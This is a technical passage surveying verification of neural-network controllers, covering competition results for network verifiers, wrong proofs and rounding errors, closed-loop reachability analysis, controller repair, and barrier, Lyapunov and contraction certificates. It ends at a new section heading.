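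The 2017 study set out ten properties. One requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and another requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Four properties now apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. Kaulen and colleagues note that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per case, and three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. In 2026, α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

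A quarter of the properties are therefore false for the networks they apply to. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because giving "clear of conflict" the worst score for a distant intruder would probably cause an unnecessary turn rather than a collision.

The 139 proofs don't show that the aircraft stay apart either. Each proof covers a single decision by one network, but the collisions Bak and Tran found came from sequences of decisions, in which each advisory also determines which network chooses the next advisory.

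### Network size and share of questions settled

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, though one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track for less popular ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of about 2,700 questions in the regular track, or 95%. Its results on six benchmarks from both tracks show how much the difficulty varies:

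| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
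| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change, so most ReLUs stay in one linear case. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet over a third of their questions went unresolved. Marzari and colleagues explain that transformers use attention and softmax, which don't split into a few linear cases as a ReLU does.

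Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, which had 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions (94%). SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds once without branching, settled 46%, so nearly half the questions didn't need the more elaborate methods.

Allowing more time doesn't always settle a question. For one new benchmark, the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers whose training was meant to make robustness easier to prove. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, 5% remained undecided overall, and 14% for the worst network.

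A policy with memory is harder to verify than a memoryless policy of the same size. Its action depends on a hidden state as well as the current observation, so X has to include every hidden state that some history could produce. Nobody knows this set exactly, and Marzari and colleagues warn that approximations of it include states that no real history produces, causing false alarms. Most existing methods avoid the problem by considering a fixed, short sequence of inputs.

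### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. To test for them, the α,β-CROWN team wrote 50 questions for the 2025 competition, each with a hidden counterexample that ordinary searches rarely find. NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of these questions, and CORA for 18. The team's own tool found all 50 counterexamples, but in 2026 it received a penalty on the next version of the benchmark.

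Some entries use methods that cannot support a proof. SobolBox evaluates a network at many points, searches for outputs more extreme than those it has found, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. On a 2025 benchmark of 1,080 properties of sentence classifiers, SobolBox reported 795 as true, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080. At least 362 of the properties that SobolBox reported as true therefore have a known counterexample.

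A wrong proof is harder to notice when no tool can find a counterexample. In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, though no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with findable counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's result therefore needs independent confirmation, especially since the tool gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

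Vibecheck, which placed second in 2026, was largely the work of an AI model. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It had no incorrect results in the regular track. This is encouraging, but the competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A better safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, would be to require each verifier to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

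### The objection from rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property of a different function from the one the deployed network computes. Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, representable numbers near one billion are 64 apart, so (10⁹ + 1) − 10⁹ evaluates to 0, while 1 + (10⁹ − 10⁹) evaluates to 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results, and a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on both.

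Rounding has already affected results. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. Under the main scoring rule, both received full points. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking the counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. Rounding may not be the whole explanation, because for larger networks NNV can use a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

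A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT came third in both years, and its developers claim this kind of soundness for calculations on ordinary processors. To cover the deployed network, the bounds must also allow for rounding in the network's calculations, in whatever order its hardware performs them.

Another reply is to leave a margin for rounding error. Suppose an engineer can show that rounding changes the braking car's output by less than 0.01 m/s². A proof that the network brakes at 5 m/s² in exact arithmetic then guarantees at least 4.99 m/s² in use, which adds at most about 8 cm to the stopping distance from 20 m/s. This probably works well for ordinary networks, whose rounding errors are usually tiny. It is weaker if someone with a reason to hide bad behaviour chose the weights, because a few very large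 numbers that cancel out can make the errors as big as in the example above.

Under stricter rules adopted for the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this only makes borderline cases reproducible, since their reference calculation also rounds.

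### Finding every unsafe input

One counterexample shows that a property is false, but an engineer who wants to repair the policy, or hand over to another controller in time, needs to know where all the failures are. Branch and bound can find them by dividing the input range into pieces and marking each one as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided. Suppose outputs below 0.5 are forbidden for the small network above. The upper half of the input range, from 1 to 2, is entirely safe. The lower half is undecided until it is split at 0.5, which leaves one safe piece and one unsafe piece, so exactly a quarter of the input range is unsafe.

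With more inputs and layers, the boundary between safe and unsafe runs at an angle through many dimensions, and the number of pieces grows very quickly. Computing the exact size of the unsafe region is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula, rather than just finding out whether one exists.

Approximate methods can be thousands of times faster. Marzari and colleagues compare several on VCAS, a collision-avoidance network that gives vertical advice:

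| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Approximation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP (linear bounds) | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe (sampling-based) | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe (sampling-based) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times as fast as the exact method. On a harder task, in which one aircraft rejoins another in formation, it found 90% of the unsafe region in 66 seconds, while PREMAP found 79% in 656 seconds.

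These maps are useful for choosing new training situations or deciding where a policy needs repair. But each of the fast methods missed roughly a tenth of the unsafe region on VCAS and up to a quarter on other tasks, so engineers can't treat the unmarked inputs as safe. To do that, they would need a map that marks every unsafe input, even if it also marks some safe ones. Methods for producing such maps exist, but according to Marzari and colleagues they still scale poorly to large policies.

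## Proving safety of the network and the physical system together

A network verifier can establish what a policy does in a given situation, but whether a car stops in time depends on where a whole series of actions leads. Closed-loop reachability analysis follows every possible trajectory at once. It repeats four stages:

1. Enclose all possible current states in a set with a simple shape, such as a box.
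2. Bound the network's actions over that set, using the bound propagation described in the previous section.
3. Push the set through the plant model, allowing for every action and disturbance within the bounds. The result contains every possible next state.
4. Check the new set against the specification, then start again from it.

The system is proved safe if the computed set never touches an unsafe state, and proved to reach its goal if the whole set ends up inside the goal region. As with network bounds, an overlap with the unsafe region is inconclusive, so most tools also simulate individual runs to look for a real violation.

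The plant also keeps moving between control decisions, so the analysis has to enclose the states in between. Otherwise, it could miss a vehicle hitting a thin obstacle between two checks.

### One step of the braking car

Suppose the gap d is between 50 and 51 m and the speed v is between 19 and 20 m/s. A network verifier has shown that the policy's acceleration stays between −3.2 and −2.8 m/s² for every gap and speed in these ranges, so the braking rate a is between 2.8 and 3.2 m/s².

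The new speed, v − 0.1a, ranges from 19 − 0.32 = 18.68 for the slowest car with the hardest braking to 20 − 0.28 = 19.72 for the fastest car with the gentlest braking.

The new gap is d − 0.1v + 0.005a. Its lowest value is 50 − 2 + 0.014 = 48.014 and its highest is 51 − 1.9 + 0.016 = 49.116.

The new box contains no collision states, so the analysis can continue. But the width of the speed interval has grown from 1 to 1.04 m/s, and the width of the gap interval from 1 to 1.102 m.

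The gap interval has to widen because faster cars cover more ground, but the speed interval does not have to. Suppose the policy brakes at 2.8 + 0.4(v − 19), so it brakes harder at higher speeds. The new speed is then 0.96v + 0.48, which lies between 18.72 and 19.68, so the true spread has narrowed to 0.96 m/s. The interval calculation paired the slowest car with the hardest braking, a combination this policy never produces.

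If the policy kept correcting speed differences at this rate for 50 steps, the true spread would shrink to 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13 m/s, while the computed spread would grow to 1.04⁵⁰, or about 7.1 m/s. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies this as a fundamental difficulty of closed loops, because the network's outputs affect its next inputs and any looseness in the bounds compounds over time.

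### Zonotopes and Taylor models

Better set representations record which quantities vary together. One such representation, the zonotope, is a centre plus several terms, each a fixed amount multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. In the example, the starting speed is 19.5 + 0.5p and the braking rate is 3 + 0.2p, with the same p. The new speed is therefore 19.2 + 0.48p, and its exact range is 18.72 to 19.68.

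A real network's output isn't a straight line, so the tool adds a term with a new unknown, such as 0.05q, to cover the difference. Every step adds more terms, and the tool eventually has to merge old ones to keep the calculation manageable, which makes the set looser again.

Zonotopes also help when a set rotates, because they can rotate with it. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45° is √2 times as wide as the square. If an analysis replaces the set with a new upright box after each such turn, it ends up after eight turns with a box 16 times as wide as the original square, even though the square itself is back where it began.

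A Taylor model represents a curved function by a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. For example, a vehicle's sideways and forward motion depend on the sine and cosine of its heading. If the heading varies by 0.005 radians either way, a tangent line approximates the cosine to within 0.0000125. If it varies by 0.5 radians, the error bound is 0.125, 10,000 times as large for a range 100 times as wide. A wide set therefore produces large errors, which make the next set wider. Tools can delay this by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces and analysing each one separately.

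### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of verification tools, with a category for neural controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. CORA uses a kind of zonotope that allows curved edges. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear bounds and JuliaReach with zonotopes. immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

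Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 cases in all. At least one tool proved that the specification holds in 14 of them, and at least one found a violation in another 7. No tool settled the remaining 2, spacecraft docking and a cart that balances a pole, for the full set of starting states.

The table gives the time each proof took, in seconds, for 11 of the questions. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

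| Question | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle: reach a goal region | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Cart with a rotating weight: stay within limits | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| Attitude control: avoid an unsafe region | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | contradictory |
| Single pendulum: stay within an angle | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violation |
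| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | undecided | 67 | 825 | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 6 s | 412 | 135 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold an altitude | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 40 s | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Cart and pole: balance | 10 s | 227, smaller starting set | undecided | – | – |

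immrax analyses a slightly different system, in which the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For attitude control, its results table records a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

The two navigation controllers are the same size, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states to make it less sensitive to small differences. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times as fast as the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. This suggests that how a network is trained can matter as much as its size in making a proof feasible.

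For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and the proof took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each position and velocity to a hundredth of its width, which reduced the set to a trillionth of its original volume.

On the docking benchmark, simulated runs appeared stable, but CORA's computed set of reachable states grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach produced a proof for half the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that varies with distance and has a curved boundary. The cart-pole benchmark is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 s, so ten seconds contain 500 decisions, each of which can add to the overestimate of the reachable states.

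Eight of the questions concern a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft, related to ACAS Xu. The specification allows for any acceleration the pilot might choose in response to an advisory, but the tools checked only two fixed strategies, in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The second strategy isn't necessarily the most dangerous over ten steps, because each acceleration also affects later advisories. The three proofs in this group therefore cover less than the specification requires.

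### Five seconds and five centimetres

The networks in these benchmarks, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, are far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can handle without a plant model.

The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons. At the start, the car ahead is 79 to 100 m away and moving at about 32 m/s, while the controlled car is moving at about 30 m/s. The lead car then brakes at about 2 m/s². The proof shows that, for the next five seconds, the controlled car stays behind the lead car by at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. The lead car is still moving at about 23 m/s when those five seconds end, so the proof doesn't cover the lead car braking to a stop.

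The unicycle benchmark is a simple model of a car. If its lengths are in metres, the car starts somewhere in a square 5 cm wide, with its heading in a range of 0.01 radians and its speed in a range of 0.01 m/s. JuliaReach still had to split this set of starting states into 21 pieces.

An engineer would need about five billion proofs to cover a 10 m by 10 m yard, at all headings and all speeds up to 2 m/s, with starting sets of this size. JuliaReach takes seven seconds per proof, so one machine would need about 1,100 years. Larger sets may well be provable in easier parts of the yard, and many machines can share the work, but a real operating domain would also include other vehicles, slopes and worn tyres.

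Comparing these results with the previous edition's gives some idea of the rate of progress. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. NNV did not take part in 2026, and the other four tools had essentially the same proofs, violations and undecided questions in both years.

The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes, down from 40, and its slowest proof for the cart with the rotating weight took 66 seconds, down from 232. Sasaki and colleagues suggest adding larger networks and more complicated plants to encourage further progress.

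### Refining the plant and the network together

Several of these tools bound the network with one method and the plant with another, which can lose some of the connection between the two. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) propose CLIPPER, an algorithm that treats all the control steps as one large network. Each curved part of the plant equations becomes a unit in that network, with linear lower and upper bounds much like those CROWN gives a ReLU. CLIPPER can then propagate linear bounds through the whole sequence back to the starting state, preserving relationships such as the one between speed and braking.

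If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It can split a neuron's input range, as network verifiers do, or split the range of a state variable at any step, such as the car's speed after two seconds. It estimates how much each split would improve the bounds and chooses the one with the largest estimated improvement.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 questions from the 2025 competition. They list eight of the specifications as true. CLIPPER certified six of these, and no tool in the comparison certified the other two, the quadrotor and spacecraft docking. For the four specifications they list as false, they compared only how quickly and tightly each tool bounded the reachable set.

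CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds for cruise control, while the other successful tools took between 10 and 111 seconds. For the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, CORA took 13 seconds, and OVERTVerify, an older tool that encodes the network and plant as a mixed-integer program, took over four and a half hours. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on both navigation controllers. Akinwande and colleagues think CLIPPER is at a disadvantage on vehicles that turn because it encloses each set in a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

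These comparisons may not apply to the original, continuous-time benchmarks. In the 2026 competition, CORA proved the quadrotor and attitude-control specifications, and CROWN-Reach proved the cruise-control specification. The discrete-time adaptations of these tools failed to prove the same specifications.

The results also show little about splitting neurons and states together, because CLIPPER never split a neuron on these benchmarks. Most of the looseness came from the plant. In the unicycle's network, only 7 of the 500 neurons were undetermined in the first pass. With the same number of splits, splitting states at later steps produced a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took somewhat more time.

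### Errors in the plant model

Akinwande and colleagues followed the organisers' advice and converted the benchmarks to discrete time with Euler's method, which treats each rate of change as constant during a step. This approximation can change whether a specification holds.

One benchmark has a cart attached to a wall by a spring, with a rotating weight inside to control it. Without control, the cart swings back and forth by the same amount indefinitely. Euler's method with a step of 0.5 s multiplies the size of the swing by √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.118, at each step, so the swing roughly triples in ten steps. The weight can push the cart only weakly, so no controller can bring the cart to the goal region in the Euler version. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that two networks bring the cart there in continuous time, while Akinwande and colleagues list both specifications as false.

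The same effect casts doubt on one of CLIPPER's six proofs, which concerns a cart that must stay between −2 and 2. The stated step is 1 s, which multiplies the swing by √2. A cart that starts at position 0.65 with velocity −0.65 reaches about −2.7 after three steps, yet the results show that CLIPPER and four other tools certified the specification. Either the experiments used a different step or the entry is wrong.

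Timing assumptions can matter in the same way. Three tools proved that a network updating its action every 0.05 s meets the single-pendulum specification. With continuous updates, immrax found a violation. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already noted this disagreement in 2025. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems, so an engineer has to know which system matches the hardware.

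The usual remedy is to treat possible error in the plant model as a disturbance. Suppose the example car's brakes deliver between 90% and 100% of the deceleration that the policy requests. Full braking is then between 4.5 and 5 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s takes up to 44.4 m instead of 40. A proof that allows for this range holds for any brakes within it, but it must exclude starts between 40 and 44.4 m.

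The unicycle is the only continuous-time benchmark in the competition whose equations include a disturbance. The disturbance is an unmodelled acceleration of up to 0.0001 m/s², about the effect of a road that rises one centimetre per kilometre. JuliaReach's proof assumes that the disturbance stays constant during the run, so it doesn't cover one that varies.

The effect of a small model error depends on whether the closed loop corrects it. Suppose the model's prediction of speed is wrong by at most e at each step. If the loop multiplies existing deviations by 0.96, as in the braking example, the accumulated error cannot exceed e/0.04 = 25e. If it multiplies them by 1.04, the bound after 50 steps is about 153e and still growing. An engineer who knows e can check whether the distance between the computed set and the unsafe states is always larger than the bound on the accumulated error.

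Finding e is often the harder part. Everett notes that the models engineers use for control design usually differ from the systems they deploy. Measuring that difference takes experiments on the physical system, and a finite number of experiments can establish a limit only with some statistical confidence. A proof that relies on such a limit therefore gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### From a fixed horizon to unlimited time

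All the competition proofs end at a fixed time horizon. A fixed-point test can sometimes remove this limit. If the set of states computed for the next step lies entirely inside the current set, all later states must also lie inside the current set. If that set and the motion between steps are safe, the system is safe for unlimited time.

A cruise controller that removes 4% of its speed error at each step turns errors between −1 and 1 m/s into errors between −0.96 and 0.96 m/s. The new range lies inside the original, so the test succeeds. The plain interval calculation gives −1.04 to 1.04 m/s, which is wider than the original range, so the test fails. For the braking car, the test succeeds once every trajectory in the set has stopped short of the obstacle.

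No algorithm can answer the unlimited-time question for every system. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Thomas Henzinger and others on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as when a collision-avoidance system changes from one advisory to another. For sufficiently general hybrid systems, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always stops with the correct answer.

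No algorithm can decide, for every system that combines continuous variables with mode switches, whether the system will ever reach a given state. Such a system can simulate any computer program, with the continuous variables storing numbers and the mode switches carrying out instructions. An algorithm that could always predict whether the system reaches a given state could therefore also predict whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

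A sound verifier for this whole class of systems therefore cannot decide every case. Particular controllers can still be proved safe, and the fixed-point test often succeeds when the closed loop settles.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, an engineer can retrain the policy, but this may introduce new failures elsewhere. ReachECO, a repair method from Kresse and colleagues, uses the failed analysis to identify which decisions need to change. With it, they made a simulated car's controller verifiable by changing 39 cells.

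ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and take a single fixed action in each. The controllers in the experiments are networks of logic gates, which can be trained by gradient descent and converted exactly into a digital circuit. Because the action in each cell is known, the analysis needs no bounds on the network. A repair adds a small circuit that changes the action only in selected cells.

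The decision that needs changing may come long before the violation. For instance, the policy that coasts at 20 m/s until it is 30 m from the obstacle should have started braking five steps earlier, at 40 m. Changing only its last few actions before the crash would not prevent it.

ReachECO runs the reachability analysis until the computed set includes an unsafe state, then tries other actions at the previous step. If none avoids the violation, it goes back another step and searches for an action that leaves a safe second action for every set of states that could follow. Each further step back adds another round of search.

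Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs while staying close to the original policy. The analysis then restarts from the first step that the changes could affect. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite. It returns either a controller that is safe under the plant model or the answer "unknown".

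They tested ReachECO on five cruise controllers that follow a car travelling at constant speed. The starting states had gaps of up to 100 m and covered about 96% of the states in which the car is closing on the one ahead but braking can still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and in each case the fixed-point test extended the proof to unlimited time. With full braking as the only repair action, this took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells, mostly near the boundary where a collision becomes unavoidable. Performance also improved, with the average reward rising from 2,434 to 3,861.

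The alternatives made larger changes or gave no proof. Retraining the same type of controller on its failures eventually produced verified policies, but it changed the action almost everywhere (97%) and required knowing in advance from which states failure was unavoidable. Another method, given only the unsafe states, fine-tuned conventional networks for 200,000 more steps, but none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test run.

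ReachECO also verified three controllers for spacecraft docking, the task for which no competition tool could prove safety from the full starting set. It used a larger starting region and followed the spacecraft until it docked, which took more than 850 steps. The repairs changed five cells in one controller, none in another and 3,309 in the third, less than 0.001% of its cells. Before repair, the third controller had been safe in only 76% of sampled runs from the starting region. The whole process took between 15 minutes and about an hour per controller. The competition's docking controller is an ordinary neural network, so its benchmark remains unsolved.

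The restriction to fixed actions in cells is serious because most learned policies don't have this form. Kresse and colleagues also derived the bounds on the plant's motion separately for each benchmark, and they tested only systems with a few state variables. They name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

Long searches also require a lot of computation. For the cruise controllers with gaps of up to 100 m, some repairs required looking at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions at each step, an 11-step search has about 285 billion possible sequences, so the experiment used only full braking.

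Knowing which states are already lost makes the search much easier. For gaps of up to 30 m, repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO kept no record of such states. It took 29 seconds when it recorded them as it found them, and 3 seconds when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set. With the exact set, no repair had to look more than one step ahead.

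## Certificates that hold for unlimited time

Reachability analysis follows a system step by step, and its overestimates tend to grow with every step. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state, and the analyst only has to prove a condition on how that number changes over one step. If the condition holds at every state in a region, it implies a claim about all later times, without anyone computing a trajectory.

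### A margin that cannot run out

The certificate for safety is a barrier function h, which is negative in every unsafe state. The braking car already has one, the margin from the first section:

h = d − v²/10

While the car brakes at rate a, the gap shrinks by v metres per second and the speed falls by a metres per second every second. The margin therefore changes at the rate

−v + (v/5) × a = −v(1 − a/5).

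As before, this is zero under full braking and negative under anything gentler. The policy may let the margin shrink, but only slowly when little is left. A common way to require this is

rate of change of h ≥ −h (per second).

At 20 m/s with 42 m to go, the margin h is 2 m, so 20(1 − a/5) can be at most 2, and the car must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. With a margin of 10 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and with 20 m it may coast.

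A margin that obeys this inequality never falls below h₀e^(−t), where h₀ is its starting value, so it never becomes negative. For a policy that acts every 0.1 s, the proof is by induction. Under the plant model, any braking rate that satisfies the inequality when the policy acts leaves at least 90% of the margin after the step. A margin that is nonnegative before the step is therefore nonnegative after it, and the same argument applies to the next step. A 2 m margin is still at least 0.00005 m after 100 steps, which is enough because safety only requires a nonnegative margin.

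The designer can choose a different limit. A limit of −10h per second would let the car coast at h = 2, which gives the first section's 42 m threshold for full braking. With a looser limit, the margin could become negative within a single step.

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The gap d doesn't work as a barrier function, even though it also turns negative exactly when the car hits the obstacle. The gap shrinks at rate v however hard the car brakes, so at 20 m/s and 2 m from the obstacle, no action satisfies the inequality.

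### Proving that the system gets somewhere

A parked car keeps its margin forever. To prove that a system reaches a target, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require V to fall by at least a fixed share κ at each step:

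V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(current state)

After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value. For the cruise controller that removes 4% of its speed error at each step, V can be the square of the error. Each step then multiplies V by 0.96², or about 0.92, so after 100 steps V is about 0.03% of its starting value.

Convergence alone doesn't guarantee safety, because a system can stray arbitrarily far before it returns to the target (Chang, Roohi and Gao, *Neural Lyapunov Control*, 2020). But because the Lyapunov function V only decreases, a trajectory that starts in the set where V is below some level ρ stays there. If that set contains no unsafe state, every trajectory that starts in it is safe and also converges.

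The analyst can check the decrease in V only over a bounded region, usually a box, and a trajectory might leave the box in one step. Yang and colleagues therefore verify that every state in the box with V < ρ satisfies the decrease condition and has its next state inside the box. They claim nothing about states with V ≥ ρ.

Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box but certified only the largest set {V < ρ} that fit inside it. In a two-dimensional example from Yang and colleagues, every step shrinks both coordinates by 10%, and V is the squared distance from the target. Every starting point in the square converges, but the earlier methods would certify only the largest disc inside it, about 79% of the area. The certified share shrinks quickly with dimension, since a ball fills only 8% of the surrounding cube in six dimensions.

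### Training a policy and its certificate together

For a simple machine, an engineer can often write down V from the machine's energy. For a neural controller, researchers usually train a second network to serve as the certificate, in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner adjusts the policy and the certificate until the conditions hold at all states in a sample.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates them.
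3. If it finds one, that state joins the sample and training resumes.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

Chang and colleagues used this loop for tasks that included landing a drone, steering a wheeled vehicle along a path and balancing a robot made of several links. Their verifier was dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas. Its small numerical tolerance means it sometimes reports a violation that isn't real, but it never misses a real one. The false alarms only add harmless training data. The certified regions were larger than those from standard linear and polynomial methods. The certificates were neural networks, but the controllers were nearly always linear functions of the state.

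Running an exact solver in every round takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues looked for violations during training with a faster gradient-based search and ran α,β-CROWN only at the end. This let them certify controllers that receive sensor readings instead of the full state and estimate the rest with another network. Such a certificate has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions, from two to four for a pendulum. They also certified a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) covers the same construction.

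Many of these proofs leave out a small ball around the target. The required decrease approaches zero there, and the verifier's bounds are too loose to distinguish a tiny decrease from none. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) acknowledges that a proof with this gap doesn't establish convergence to the target itself. For a cruise controller, such a proof might show that the speed error falls below 0.01 m/s but not that it vanishes, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

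A more serious problem is that the loop is not guaranteed to end. If the verifier keeps finding violations, the policy may be unsafe, the certificate network may be too small to represent a valid function, or training may be stuck. The verifier may also run out of time before finding a violation or a proof. None of these outcomes shows that the system can fail, because the certificate's conditions can be violated without the system failing.

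### From pendulums to robot arms and platoons

Verification time rises steeply with the complexity of the system. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking the decrease condition took less than a second for an inverted pendulum. For a SCARA arm, a robot common in assembly work, it took between 5 and 9.5 hours on a graphics processor and more than 12 hours on an ordinary processor. Checking that V is positive took less than ten seconds on the graphics processor. The decrease condition is harder to check because it also involves the arm's equations of motion.

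Systems with many similar parts can be easier to verify than their size suggests. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) covers platoons of vehicles, in which a small disturbance at the front must not grow towards the back. Checking a reduced set of the vehicles took an average of 1,108 seconds for a platoon of 50, while full retraining and verification did not finish in four hours. This shortcut doesn't help with a single drone or arm, whose state variables all affect each other.

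A Lyapunov function shows convergence to a fixed target, but a drone has to follow a different path on every flight. A contraction certificate shows that any two trajectories of the closed loop approach each other, so the drone converges to the planned path if that path is one of those trajectories. The certificate is a way of measuring distance that can vary from state to state. Under this measure, the distance between neighbouring states must always shrink at some rate c. Adding up these small distances along a line between two trajectories shows that the whole distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct).

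*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) applied this to a quadrotor with ten state variables: three each for position, velocity and orientation, plus thrust. The certificate covers positions within a cube 20 m wide, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. The distance shrinks at 10% per second, so it halves about every seven seconds.

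One method puts the verifier's bounds directly into the training loss, so the proof is complete when the loss reaches zero. The bounds give a range for each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix. Checking every combination of extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, about 10³⁰, but a 1994 theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Training and proof together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The number of tests still doubles with each additional variable, so 30 variables would need about a billion.

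This is impressive for ten dimensions, but the guarantee applies only while the drone and the path between the trajectories stay inside the region, and the certificate doesn't show that they will. In simulation, some trajectories left the region, though the controller brought them back. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for staying inside. For a hovering drone, this condition covers only starting positions within about 5.6 cm of the intended one, even if everything else is exactly right. The full condition may allow larger errors, but it is difficult to compute. The method also doesn't limit the commands the controller can issue, although real motors have limits.

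### A certificate for random disturbances

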